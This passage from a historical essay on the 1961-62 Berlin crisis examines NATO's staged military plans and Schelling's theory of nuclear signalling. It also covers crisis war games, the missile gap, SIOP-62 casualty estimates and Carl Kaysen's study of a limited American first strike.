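| Charlie Three | Up to four divisions advance along the autobahn as far as the Elbe | Can go further, but losses would weaken the defence of Western Europe |
| Charlie Four | Up to four divisions seize the high ground of the Thuringian Forest | Useful for defending Western Europe, but hard to justify as a way to reopen the road |
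| Delta | Navies watch, search, seize or blockade Soviet-bloc ships | Fairly low risk of escalation, but little connection with Berlin |

None of the planned ground attacks would have reached Berlin. Even Charlie Three would have stopped at the Elbe, less than halfway there. The attackers would have seized some East German territory and waited for the Soviet government to reconsider. Norstad expected such an attack to serve its purpose "probably within hours".

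The plans with the clearest military benefits had the least to do with the road. Alpha Two could have destroyed much of the communist air force in East Germany, but in their 1962 paper the allied officials wanted the first operations to avoid looking like an attack on Soviet control of Eastern Europe. A raid on airfields in several Soviet-allied states would very likely have looked like one. Charlie Two had a similar problem, and SHAPE later moved the plan's objective from the Kassel area to an autobahn entrance near Eisenach to connect it more closely with access to Berlin.

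SHAPE also doubted that NATO was strong enough to support these operations. Nearly all of them would probably meet superior forces soon after they began, and the Soviets might respond by taking West Berlin. Before starting any BERCON operation, the allies would have to go on full alert and accept that general war might follow. Even a major Live Oak operation would require measures such as censoring private communications and preparing to evacuate civilians from some areas. To the Soviets, Western Europe would have looked ready for general war well before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

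### The first nuclear weapon

NSAM 109 divided Phase IV, the nuclear phase, into selective attacks, limited tactical use and general war. The allies would use selective attacks mainly to show that they were willing to use nuclear weapons. With limited tactical use, they would also try to help their troops on the battlefield.

Canadian diplomats at NATO asked for details of the selective use of nuclear weapons. The alliance's Standing Group, a committee of American, British and French officers, answered in *Berlin Contingency Planning* on 18 October 1962. In one version of Bravo, NATO would explode a weapon without attacking a target, preferably near a Soviet military complex. It would try to harm nobody but make sure that people on the ground saw the explosion. In another version, NATO would attack a military target away from towns. The officers said that if NATO chose the first version,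 it would have to make clear to the Soviet authorities that the explosion was deliberate. Norstad alone would direct the use of the weapons, after governments had authorised it. Maloney, a historian of the BERCON plans, argues that the planning shows how far allies, particularly Canada, could influence American strategy.

Schelling's paper "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", dated 5 July 1961, had given Kennedy a theory of how such an explosion might work. It began with a small force on the autobahn. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, if the force met resistance, the United States would use nuclear weapons with restraint while sending messages to Soviet leaders. The aim was to bargain with the Soviet government, and the nuclear explosions would succeed if they made it stop, whatever their effect on the battle. This extended Schelling's idea of a threat that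 leaves something to chance into nuclear war.

He thought the Soviets were unlikely to let the United States alone set a precedent for using nuclear weapons, so they might fire a few of their own. American officials therefore needed to work out in advance how to interpret a Soviet reply, because they would have little time in a crisis. They also had to consider that the Soviets might be the first to use nuclear weapons in a limited way. Bundy noted that the paper made a "deep impression" on Kennedy, who read it at Hyannis Port that month.

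On 10 October, when Kennedy discussed Poodle Blanket with his advisers, he asked whether the first two nuclear steps could happen without leading to the third. Nitze answered that they would make the Soviets much more tempted to launch a strategic nuclear attack. If the United States was going to use nuclear weapons, he said, it should seriously consider striking Soviet nuclear forces first. McNamara, who was also there, disagreed.

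Nitze's office had written the sequence in NSAM 109, but Nitze, one of its chief sponsors, did not believe in two of the steps. Kennedy approved it less than two weeks later with the disagreement unresolved.

SHAPE's planners also warned that a small nuclear demonstration could give the Soviets an "excuse" for a much larger nuclear response, which might bring them a significant military advantage. The planners still thought a demonstration was less likely to cause rapid escalation than adding nuclear weapons to the other BERCON plans.

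The danger Nitze described might also have made Schelling's demonstration work. If Soviet leaders had been certain that a few nuclear explosions could never lead to general war, the explosions would have frightened them much less. But Schelling's scheme required two governments to exchange precise messages through nuclear explosions within hours, and to believe each other's promises of restraint. If the Soviets took the first explosion as the beginning of an all-out attack, nobody would have had time to correct them. Neither Schelling nor Nitze could test how Soviet leaders would react.

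### Playing through the crisis

The nearest thing to a test was a weekend game in which senior officials would make decisions in an imaginary Berlin crisis. Nitze (1961) invited them on 22 August 1961 in *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*. He feared damaging rumours if the news got out, so he gave the game the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning". The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the military, prepared it. Schelling was on the list to help run it, and the proposed players included Bundy, Kissinger and Acheson.

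Teams of about four people each played the Soviet government (Red) and the American government (Blue). They started from a written scenario in which a military step was imminent or had already begun. In each round, both teams wrote down their next move, what they expected the other side to do and how they would respond. A third team, Control, then worked out what would happen if both sides carried out their plans. It gave Red and Blue different reports because rival governments would have different intelligence. Control also played the other countries and could add accidents. After four rounds, everyone saw the other side's papers and discussed the exercise. Nitze's office asked the teams to find the best strategy for each side, not to imitate real Soviet or American leaders.

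According to the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House played a Berlin crisis game from 8 to 11 September. Another followed at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October, just before Nitze's staff finished Poodle Blanket.

Schelling later told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy, in his games of the early 1960s, to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first such game he took part in focused on the headquarters of the American bomber force, because its designers expected the important events to move there soon. But over many games, "nothing much ever happened" at the headquarters, because players rarely came close to using any nuclear weapon. The control team gave players false information to make them more aggressive, but this rarely worked.

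The players were also reluctant to let Soviet and American soldiers shoot at each other. Red preferred to use East German troops. Each side tried to force the other to make the next dangerous move. Schelling found that a quick response often mattered more than a large one, so a platoon available within a day might be as effective as a company that came later. He attributed the players' general caution to the kind of people who reached high office. They would not do in a game what they thought reckless in real life, and they assumed that Soviet officials were much the same.

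Schelling was speaking about several years of games, so his description may not fit every move of September 1961. Americans also played the Soviets, and nobody was exhausted or afraid for his family. Nitze's own office warned that a single game could not predict an outcome or test a policy. The results give some reason to think that officials would not have stumbled quickly into nuclear war. They also suggest that the people who would have had to carry out Phase IV would have looked hard for a reason not to, which casts some doubt on the deterrent threat.

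In another game, American, British, French and German players tested an agreement that a crisis would go through fixed stages, with decisions for each stage made in advance. This sounds very like the Berlin sequence, though Schelling did not name it. After two and a half days, the players agreed that the procedure had mainly changed the wording of their arguments. They now argued about which stage they were in instead of what to do next.

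### Norstad says no

Norstad had much the same objection to NSAM 109. In his November 1961 draft, he agreed that NATO needed plans for many levels of fighting but wrote that it could not count on using them in any particular order, because the Soviets would influence timing and action at least as much as the West. He also rejected the idea of trading ground "meter by meter", because he valued any piece of East Germany less than a piece of a NATO country he had to defend.

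In other respects Norstad was closer to Eisenhower than to Kennedy. If the probe and the sanctions failed, he saw no acceptable alternative to direct military action, and said this might be "general war, initiated by the West". He would use limited attacks if the Soviets still doubted that the West was serious, or if the Western public was not yet ready for something larger. These options included selective nuclear use, alone or with ground and air attacks, while Kennedy had put nuclear weapons in a later phase. Still, Norstad told Kennedy he expected to get through this round of the crisis without any shooting.

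The State and Defense Departments studied the draft, and Kennedy sent Norstad their comments in a White House letter of 5 December. Rusk and McNamara went to Paris the following week to discuss it with him. Norstad still told Kennedy on 10 January 1962 that he would not turn the policy into specific instructions for allied staff officers (Hattori 2009, *ケネディ政権の柔軟反応戦略に対するノースタッドの異議申し立て*, a Japanese study of Norstad's resistance to flexible response).

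General Norstad served NATO as well as the United States, which makes his refusal to pass on NSAM 109, his own president's policy, look less like insubordination. NATO's members had not agreed to the policy, and several disliked it for their own reasons.

### London, Paris and Bonn

Macmillan wanted talks with the Soviet Union, and during his visit to Moscow in early 1959 the Soviet government agreed to a meeting of foreign ministers. The visit annoyed Adenauer, who feared that Britain would sacrifice German interests to get an agreement. But Britain was small, crowded and within easy reach of Soviet bombers, so Macmillan had good reason to find out whether a settlement was possible before risking a war.

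His government was also cautious about the sequence. In September 1962 the Americans, French and West Germans more or less agreed on applying naval sanctions early, while the British wanted to wait. On a White House tape published in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), Rusk put this down to "long-standing attitudes toward maritime matters". Britain depended on sea trade and had more to lose if both sides began stopping ships. But the British were not refusing to defend Berlin, and Nitze said at the same meeting that he thought London had approved the whole paper except one sentence about suspending flights.

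Charles de Gaulle, the French president, used the firmest language of the allied leaders and was the least willing to negotiate. He believed that Khrushchev was bluffing and that offering talks under threat would only encourage him. The French even wanted to remove a mention of the United Nations from Phase II. Yet de Gaulle doubted the American guarantee on which this firmness depended. When Kennedy visited Paris just before the Vienna summit, de Gaulle asked him whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. He thought no country could be sure that another would commit suicide for it, and he was building French nuclear weapons partly for that reason.

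De Gaulle's government contributed only modest ground forces. Kennedy complained to Eisenhower in September 1962 that France had a division and a half in West Germany, although its NATO goal was four. He had raised this with the French ambassador that morning, and the ambassador had said that France was keeping its other divisions "for the defense of France". De Gaulle could be firm partly because American troops would have to do much of the fighting. But he was consistent in one respect, because if only the fear of nuclear war kept the Soviets out of Berlin, he had little reason to prepare for a long war without nuclear weapons.

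Adenauer feared both that the Americans would abandon West Germany to avoid a nuclear war and that a war would be fought on German soil, and it was hard to allay both fears at once. Eisenhower saw him on 2 August 1962 and described the conversation to Kennedy the following month. Adenauer had picked up a book by Maxwell Taylor, whom Kennedy had just chosen to lead the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and said that its ideas would have "disastrous consequences" in Western Europe. He took Taylor's case for conventional forces to mean that America was again ready to see Europe overrun and liberate it later, as in the Second World War. He asked when the Americans would use nuclear weapons if they began fighting without them. He suspected they would wait until they were in danger themselves, by which time Europe would be lost.

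Norstad's planners had given him some grounds for this. They admitted in March 1962 that if a major attack came, NATO's forces would take up positions well to the west of the border, leaving large German cities lightly defended. They also listed Soviet attacks to seize Hamburg and Munich among the risks of the BERCON plans. Kennedy told Eisenhower that the Germans worried that the Soviets would take Hamburg and then offer to negotiate.

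Adenauer wanted the Soviets to expect an early nuclear response so that nobody would ever have to carry it out. He thought that preparing to fight without nuclear weapons weakened that expectation. But he did not want a nuclear war over Berlin, and many of the first tactical nuclear weapons would have exploded on German territory, east or west. After talking to him in November 1961, Acheson reported in a letter that Adenauer rejected the use of nuclear weapons in the Berlin crisis and thought negotiation was the only option, because NATO's conventional forces were too weak.

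Khrushchev noticed these differences. In September 1962 he told Stewart Udall, Kennedy's secretary of the interior, that if any "lunatics" in America wanted war, Western Europe would hold them back.

### How early is "early"?

By the summer of 1962 NATO had the BERCON and MARCON plans, and Kennedy had to approve an American position on how to use them. His first briefing, on 19 July, went badly. A White House aide quoted by Burr concluded that the president "never clearly understood" where these plans fitted into the rest of the Berlin planning. Kennedy was fairly familiar with Poodle Blanket, so his staff arranged a second briefing that started from that plan. John Ausland, a diplomat on the State Department's Berlin Task Force, gave it on 9 August, and Kennedy secretly recorded it.

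Ausland's briefing led to a discussion of how soon NATO should expect to use tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield. Some European governments wanted to plan for early use. Kennedy at first dismissed the question as "theoretical", since nobody could decide it until a crisis came. Rusk and McNamara persuaded him that it had immediate practical consequences. If Washington agreed to early use, it could no longer ask the allies to pay for more soldiers, because those soldiers would have little to do. Rusk and McNamara also doubted that the Europeans would behave as their defence officials said. Presidents and prime ministers would need time to convince themselves that using nuclear weapons was justified, and meanwhile soldiers would have to hold off the Soviet army.

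Kennedy told Eisenhower on 10 September that if Berlin did not exist, Adenauer would be "perfectly right" to want nuclear weapons used immediately, because a Soviet attack across the West German border would have to be deliberate and would signal war. But in Berlin the West might have to use gradually increasing force to keep open a road through enemy territory. He quoted General Clay as telling him, "You can't go up the autobahn waving an atom bomb." Nobody could start a nuclear war over a bridge the other side had blown up. Senator Fulbright had asked Eisenhower about the same bridges in 1959.

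Eisenhower replied with a story about Khrushchev's visit to Camp David. Khrushchev had boasted that he could put ten divisions into Germany for every one the Americans sent. Eisenhower said he had answered flatly that he did not intend to fight a conventional war, and that Khrushchev had called this a relief, since neither of them could afford one. The story shows why Adenauer missed Eisenhower, though he was recalling it three years later and it flatters him a little.

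That same day, Bundy told Kennedy in *Preferred Sequence of Military Actions in the Berlin Conflict* that Norstad still had three objections. Norstad did not think anyone could predict the sequence, and preferred an unordered list of possible actions. He wanted to brief NATO orally, because a written paper might leak or divide the allies. He also thought the restrictions on nuclear weapons before Phase IV denied him the means to do his job. Like the French and the Germans, though probably for different reasons, he leaned towards selective nuclear use after less conventional fighting than Washington wanted. Nitze replied that the sequence was only a framework for planning, that a written paper was less likely to confuse people, and that nuclear weapons used as early as Norstad seemed to prefer would not achieve their purpose.

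Kennedy and his advisers went through the draft that evening, and Naftali and Zelikow published their conversation. When Kennedy asked which NATO countries had met their force targets, his advisers named only Canada and the United States, though someone added that Belgium was close. McNamara said that none of the European forces were ready to fight. Each country would have to call up reserves in Phase II to prepare for Phase III, he said, but he hoped the call-up would make Phase III unnecessary.

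Kennedy worried most about the wording. He thought a sentence about stopping flights to Berlin if the losses were too great sounded as if the West would try, lose some planes and give up. He also questioned a reference to the "initiation" of nuclear action, which made plain that the West might use nuclear weapons first. His advisers changed it to "resort to", although Nitze had just explained that the other allies needed to realise the West might have to do so. Kennedy then agreed to the American position.

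Under the revised paper, which the four governments' officials discussed two days later, the allies should take "all practicable advantage" of non-nuclear action before using nuclear weapons, as Washington wanted. But they also had to be ready to use nuclear weapons at any time if the Soviet response clearly required it, and Nitze thought this met Norstad's main point. If the first conventional operations failed, the allies might widen them, add another or take "some form of nuclear action", and the officials declined to say which was more likely. They said only that events in Phase IV would be "dominated by the nuclear equation". The text supports Burr's conclusion that the group was trying to paper over the disagreement.

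Rusk still thought an agreement would be useful. According to *Meeting with West German Foreign Minister Gerhard Schroeder*, an annotated White House transcript, he urged the allied ambassadors to accept the plan because he hoped the Soviets would notice their unity and step back. On 28 September McNamara told reporters that the United States would use "whatever weapons are needed" to protect its vital interests, including access to Berlin, but he did not say when it would use them.

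Some Europeans raised de Gaulle's question again in 2025, when they doubted that President Donald Trump would defend them against Russia. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to be the German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain on whether their nuclear weapons could help protect Germany. In March the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered a debate about this but insisted that the president of France would still decide whether to use French weapons. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent. In February 2026 Merz told the Munich Security Conference that he had begun talks with Macron on European deterrence. France has more at stake in Europe's survival than the United States does, but a Polish or Lithuanian leader relying on a French guarantee could still ask whether France would risk Paris to defend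 Warsaw or Vilnius.

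## Could the United States have struck first and limited the damage?

On 10 October 1961, Nitze urged Kennedy to consider striking Soviet nuclear forces first. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he said the United States could "in some real sense be victorious" in the resulting exchange, but might well lose if it let the Soviets strike first. His confidence would have surprised many Americans a year earlier, when they had heard throughout the 1960 presidential campaign that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles.

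### The missile gap

Kennedy and other Democrats had campaigned on the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. American intelligence agencies had given them some reason to believe it. A CIA paper from May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, lists the agencies' forecasts from the year before. The agencies disagreed widely, but all expected the number of Soviet ICBMs to rise steeply.

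American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had enough new evidence to issue a very different estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
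| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| All agencies, 21 September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The analysts thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBM, which was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to wait for a better one. The analysts had good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, so they allowed for some they had missed. They probably allowed for too many, since a 1994 article in The American Prospect gives the number in place as four, at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

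Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff, later said that the missile gap turned out to have "the other sign", meaning that it favored the United States. His September study, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), listed 79 American ICBMs, 80 missiles on Polaris submarines and more than 1,200 B-47, B-52 and B-58 bombers.

The Soviet Union could still attack the United States, mostly with bombers and submarines, according to the September estimate. Kaysen credited it with 70 heavy bombers and 400 medium ones. It could barely reach American cities with missiles, but it could destroy much of Western Europe. The estimate confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at NATO countries between Norway and Turkey.

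On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told business leaders in Virginia that the United States knew this. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed parts of it and called it the administration's sternest warning yet. Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value, but he gave no figure for Soviet missiles.

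Burr (2001) explains in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that Kennedy wanted the speech to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating. The speech cannot have caused Khrushchev to give up his December deadline, because he had done that four days earlier.

Gilpatric was talking about retaliation when he said that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction". He did not claim that the United States could attack first and escape serious damage. A Soviet general might still have worried about an American first strike, because if the Americans knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, they probably also knew where those missiles were.

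### One plan for every war

In 1961 the United States had only one plan for general war, SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the 1962 fiscal year. It took effect on 1 April and grew out of a request by Eisenhower. On 20 November 1958, ten days after Khrushchev opened the Berlin crisis, Eisenhower heard a study of a nuclear war in which American forces attacked every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), he thought this was about enough destruction and that going further would be wrong. He asked whether aiming at military targets, cities or a mixture would best deter the Soviets. The officers who studied the question recommended an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities.

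Kaysen summarised the resulting plan for two cases. In the first, only the alert force, the bombers and missiles kept ready to go at short notice, would launch. In the second, the United States would have about 28 hours to prepare and would launch everything.

| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers, missiles and other delivery vehicles | 874 | 2,258 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,447 | 3,423 |
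| Aiming points | 480 | 1,077 |
| Soviet urban-industrial targets | 199 | 295 |
| Deaths in the Soviet Union | 37% (80 million) | 54% (117 million) |
| Deaths in China | 10% (65 million) | 16% (104 million) |
| Deaths in Eastern Europe | 1.4 million | 4 million |

The percentages come from Kaysen's tables. The numbers of Soviet and Chinese dead were calculated by applying those percentages to populations of 217 million and 650 million, which the Joint Chiefs used in June 1961, according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Unredacted gives 108 million Soviet dead for the full force, but that is only half of 217 million. The planners counted only casualties in the first 72 hours, so the true toll would have been higher. They expected at least 16 million casualties in the United States.

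The numbers were so large partly because the planners assigned several weapons to the same target, expecting an average weapon to reach it and explode only 57% of the time. For one target, whose name the censors removed, they scheduled three different types of missile and three B-52s.

SIOP-62 had 16 "options", but they differed only in how many hours the forces had to prepare. A president could not choose to attack only military targets. China would be attacked even if it had stayed out of the war, and most of the dead in Eastern Europe would be Poles, whose country contained Soviet air defences. In a memorandum of 7 July quoted by The American Prospect, Bundy warned Kennedy that the plan called for "shooting off everything we have in one shot".

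### A bad fit for a blocked road

Kaysen pointed out that if the Soviets met each Western force on the road to Berlin with a bigger one, the United States would eventually have to move from local action to general war, and its only plan for that was SIOP-62. He asked whether killing more than a third of the Soviet population was an appropriate next step after the defeat of three divisions at the East German border. "Will the President be ready to take it?" he wrote. Khrushchev could also ask whether the President would order such an attack.

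The plan would also have made Soviet retaliation almost certain. Soviet radar would have detected so many bombers long before they arrived, and because they were coming to destroy Soviet cities, Soviet commanders would have had no reason to spare American ones. Kaysen complained that military planners assumed the Soviets would hit cities whatever the United States did, and never considered that American targeting might affect Soviet targeting. He also mocked their idea of victory, writing that the United States had "somehow or other" won if it lost 30% of its people and the communist countries lost 60%.

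Kaysen thought that if tension over Berlin lasted for months, some Soviet action would probably look enough like an attack for the United States to launch its bombers. They would fly for about six hours to a line where they had to turn back unless they received a further order. After returning, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. American forces would be much weaker for part of a day, so the Soviets might stage a false alarm. Kaysen also feared that American commanders, knowing how exposed they would be after a recall, might refuse to believe that an alarm was false.

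### Forty-one bombers

Kaysen had picked bombing targets in Germany during the Second World War. In the summer of 1961 he and Harry Rowen, one of McNamara's senior staff, asked what the United States could do instead of SIOP-62 if it decided to start a general war. On 5 September Kaysen sent General Taylor a proposal to attack as few targets as possible, concentrate on the weapons that could reach the United States, and avoid Soviet cities.

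American missiles were too unreliable and inaccurate for the job, so he chose bombers. He counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases they would pass through on the way to the United States, and eight possible ICBM sites with two aiming points each. That made 88 aiming points. Smith (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a summary that an Air Force officer on Taylor's staff wrote two days later, sets out the rest of the arithmetic. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62. Some targets were so close together that 21 bombers could each hit two of them within 20 minutes. The first wave therefore needed

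88 − 26 − 21 = 41 bombers.

Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the planes on the way, which raised the number needed to 55. The planes would spread out, cross the Soviet border at many points and fly low, where Soviet air defences were weak. No more than 15 minutes would pass between the first bomb and the last. The bombs would explode in the air, which produces less fallout than a ground explosion. Kaysen thought the first wave would kill fewer than a million Soviet people, and probably not many more than 500,000. SIOP-62's alert force would have killed about 80 million.

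The United States would then tell Khrushchev what it had done and offer him terms. Most American bombers would still be in reserve, and Soviet cities would still be standing. Khrushchev would know that he could lose them all if he used his remaining weapons against American or European cities. This was close to Schelling's idea of bargaining with nuclear explosions, but Schelling wanted to frighten the Soviet government, while Kaysen also wanted to disarm it.

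### What could go wrong

Kaysen would not predict how many Americans would die, because the number of Soviet weapons that reached their targets could be anything from zero to nearly the whole force. But he estimated that if the raid almost succeeded and only a few megatons fell on American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die. A few large bombs, he wrote, could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago.

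He assumed that a Soviet ICBM carried a seven-megaton warhead and a medium bomber carried two one-megaton bombs, so one missile, or two or three bombers, could do that much damage. Even the low end of his range is more than twice the population of West Berlin.

The plan had other weaknesses, most of which Kaysen admitted. American intelligence might have missed some ICBM sites. The Soviets might have moved their bombers to other airfields or put some in the air armed, and their missile submarines might already be at sea. He called the loss rate of one quarter "quite arbitrary", and it did not include planes shot down by Soviet defences. A larger raid would allow for more losses but would be easier to detect. He also admitted that nobody could know whether Khrushchev would respond to the threats and offers as hoped.

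Kaysen paid less attention to timing. The United States would launch its surprise attack just after losing a battle in Germany, when Soviet commanders would have good reason to expect an attack. A few weeks later, General Lemnitzer told Kennedy how quickly the Soviets could fire their missiles. They might need up to three hours if crews were on routine standby and the missiles were unfuelled, but only 5 to 10 minutes if crews were on alert and the missiles were fuelled. Kaysen's plan allowed up to 15 minutes between the first explosion and the last, so crews on alert could have had time to fire.

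Europe was an even bigger problem. Kaysen apparently allowed for 25 aiming points to cover the missiles that threatened Western Europe. He wanted Europe-based fighters and carrier planes to attack these missiles just after the first wave, or else to rely on threats to keep the Soviets from firing them. Sixteen days later, the new intelligence estimate put the number of medium-range missile sites in the western Soviet Union at about 75. So although the new evidence made a first strike look safer for Americans, it made one look more dangerous for people in Germany, France and Britain.

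### The generals' answer

Lemnitzer replied to Kaysen's study on 11 October. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence", which was true, since the armed services had previously made separate plans and sometimes assigned the same target more than once. He agreed that a president should have more choice but said American forces were too vulnerable to allow it. A government can hold weapons in reserve only if they will survive an attack, and many American bombers and missiles would not. He promised more flexibility in the next plan, SIOP-63. Burr notes that Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, because SIOP-62 already allowed it if the United States had clear warning of a Soviet attack.

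The Chiefs had another reason to distrust the idea. In June they had estimated that a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42% of Soviet strategic forces. That figure may understate how effective the attack would have been. Kaysen's tables show the alert force destroying all 76 of the most important bomber airfields, so the Chiefs were probably also counting many reserve airfields and lesser installations. Even so, bombing the airfields would not have destroyed planes that had already left them.

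Some of Kaysen's civilian colleagues objected for a different reason. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, the interviewer told Kaysen that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, and Marcus Raskin, another White House aide, had strongly criticised the study. Kaysen accepted that drawing up a plan can be the first step towards using it. But he thought a president who had only a plan for an enormous attack might be more likely to order one. He also said that he and Rowen had never thought carrying out their plan would be a good idea, and that they had made only rough calculations and "weren't very confident" in them. By 1986 he doubted there was any sensible way to make a small nuclear attack.

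### How seriously did Kennedy take it?

Before Kaysen wrote anything, Kennedy was already thinking about using nuclear weapons first. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* includes a record of his meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 27 July, two days after his television speech. He told them that in a war in Central Europe the critical point would be to use nuclear weapons "at a crucial moment before they use them". He asked whether he could make that decision without the enemy finding out. He also asked to see every agreement that required him to consult the British, French and Canadians before a nuclear attack. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, said American planes could leave without notice only from the bases in Spain.

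The military briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62 on 13 September, and on 19 September Taylor gave him the summary of Kaysen's study. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* relayed Kennedy's questions for General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force. Kennedy asked whether Power could leave whole areas out of the attack, whether Power could stop the other weapons if the first destroyed a target, and what would happen after a false alarm. He also asked whether the United States could attack the missiles facing Europe without losing surprise, and he wanted to be sure that he could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered.

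Taylor drafted these questions and Kennedy agreed to send them, though historians often quote them as evidence of Kennedy's own thinking. They show what Kennedy was willing to ask but may be weaker evidence of what he wanted to do.

Kennedy met Power on 20 September. Kaysen's plan does not appear in the short record of the meeting. Power said the Americans had usable photographs of only 10% of the Soviet Union, so there might be many more missiles than the 20 or so launch pads they had found. Lemnitzer and Taylor disagreed. Power also said that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. According to the record, Kennedy did not respond to this, but he did ask how long the Soviets needed to launch their missiles.

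A president planning to use Kaysen's plan would have needed to know that, but so would one worried about a surprise attack. Kaysen recalled that McNamara later had his staff work out a more careful version. Kaysen had also drafted an order for alternative war plans, with a progress report due by 25 September, but the State Department's editors found no such report. Burr doubts that Kennedy's interest was strong and thinks he cared more about avoiding any use of nuclear weapons. That seems right. Kennedy wanted to know whether a limited first strike was possible, but there is no sign that he decided to prepare one.

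### The briefing of 20 July

Heather Purcell and the economist James Galbraith argued in a 1994 article for The American Prospect that military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with a plan for a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in late 1963. They dated the presentation to 20 July 1961, five days before his speech on Berlin.

Purcell and Galbraith relied on a memorandum that Colonel Howard Burris wrote for Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who had missed the meeting. Burris reported that the briefing assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963" after a period of rising tension, but he did not say which side would attack. Kennedy then asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He also asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, and Allen Dulles said it would be much less effective because there would be fewer missiles. Purcell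 and Galbraith concluded that the attacker was the United States, which would have a large lead in missiles by late 1963.

The official summary contradicts them. The National Security Archive published excerpts from it in 2014, after years of requests. The briefing came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret group that studied the effects of a nuclear war each year but did not write war plans. In its 1961 study, the Soviet Union attacked first, starting with submarine missiles aimed at American bomber bases, and the United States retaliated. In this scenario, between 48 and 71 million Americans died, and after a month 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China were also dead.

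The Burris memorandum fits this version quite well. Kennedy is unlikely to have asked whether anyone had studied a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union if he had just heard a briefing about one. Dulles's answer also makes sense, because the agencies had forecast a steep rise in Soviet missiles between 1961 and 1963.

Purcell and Galbraith were right that American officials studied striking first. The subcommittee's reports for 1962 and 1963 both included hypothetical wars that began with an American pre-emptive attack. The 1962 report, about a war that started in Vietnam, concluded that the "net balance" would favour the United States, although millions of people would die in each country.

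Kennedy may have reacted to the 1961 briefing by telling Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." Bundy and Rusk both recorded the remark, but writers disagree about its date. Gilpatric recalled that Kennedy walked out midway through the briefing and never had another. He was wrong about at least the second point, since Kennedy attended the subcommittee's next briefing in 1962.

### What was superiority worth?

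Nitze said in London in December 1961 that the West had "a definite nuclear superiority", which he considered especially important when seen from the Soviet side. On this view, this superiority would make Soviet leaders more careful about starting a fight on the autobahn, even if the United States could not escape a nuclear war unharmed. They would know that their side would suffer far more, and that an American president who saw war coming had a strong reason to strike first.

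The earlier example with invented numbers supports part of this argument. In that example, a first strike that halved the American loss raised the risk of war the United States would accept from 20% to 40%. If the strike also doubled the Soviet loss, from 100 to 200, the risk the Soviet Union would accept would fall from about 9% to about 5% (10/210). Both changes would give the United States an advantage in a contest of risk.

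The sceptics answer that once the damage is large enough, differences in its size matter less to leaders. A Soviet leader who expected to lose Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev might not be much more cautious if he expected to lose 200 smaller towns as well. An American president would care more about whether New York survived than about whether the Soviet Union lost twice as many people.

Much of the American government's analysis supported the sceptics. According to the State Department, a Pentagon study group told McNamara in January 1961 that attacking Soviet forces was not a "high confidence measure" for avoiding unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first. The National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* records Kennedy saying that, as he understood McNamara's position, the United States could not strike first without suffering "an inordinate amount of damage",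 because some Soviet missiles might be in protected sites or on submarines.

Sorensen later wrote that the 1961 briefing confirmed what Kennedy already knew, including that neither side could strike first without suffering a devastating reply. Purcell and Galbraith object that this was not yet true, because the Soviet Union had so few working ICBMs. They have a point about missiles launched from Soviet territory, but bombers and submarines could also have destroyed American cities. They also say almost nothing about Europe. The Soviets could have answered an attack on their ICBMs by firing hundreds of shorter-range missiles at the countries the United States was supposed to defend. Kennedy would also have had to consult some of those countries before attacking from their bases, and they would have had good reasons to refuse.

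Soviet leaders could not be sure that an American president would weigh all this as carefully as his advisers did. Some American generals believed in striking first, and Kaysen, a civilian economist, made a small first strike look almost reasonable in his study. American nuclear superiority may therefore have made the Soviets more cautious without giving Kennedy an attack he would have wanted to order.

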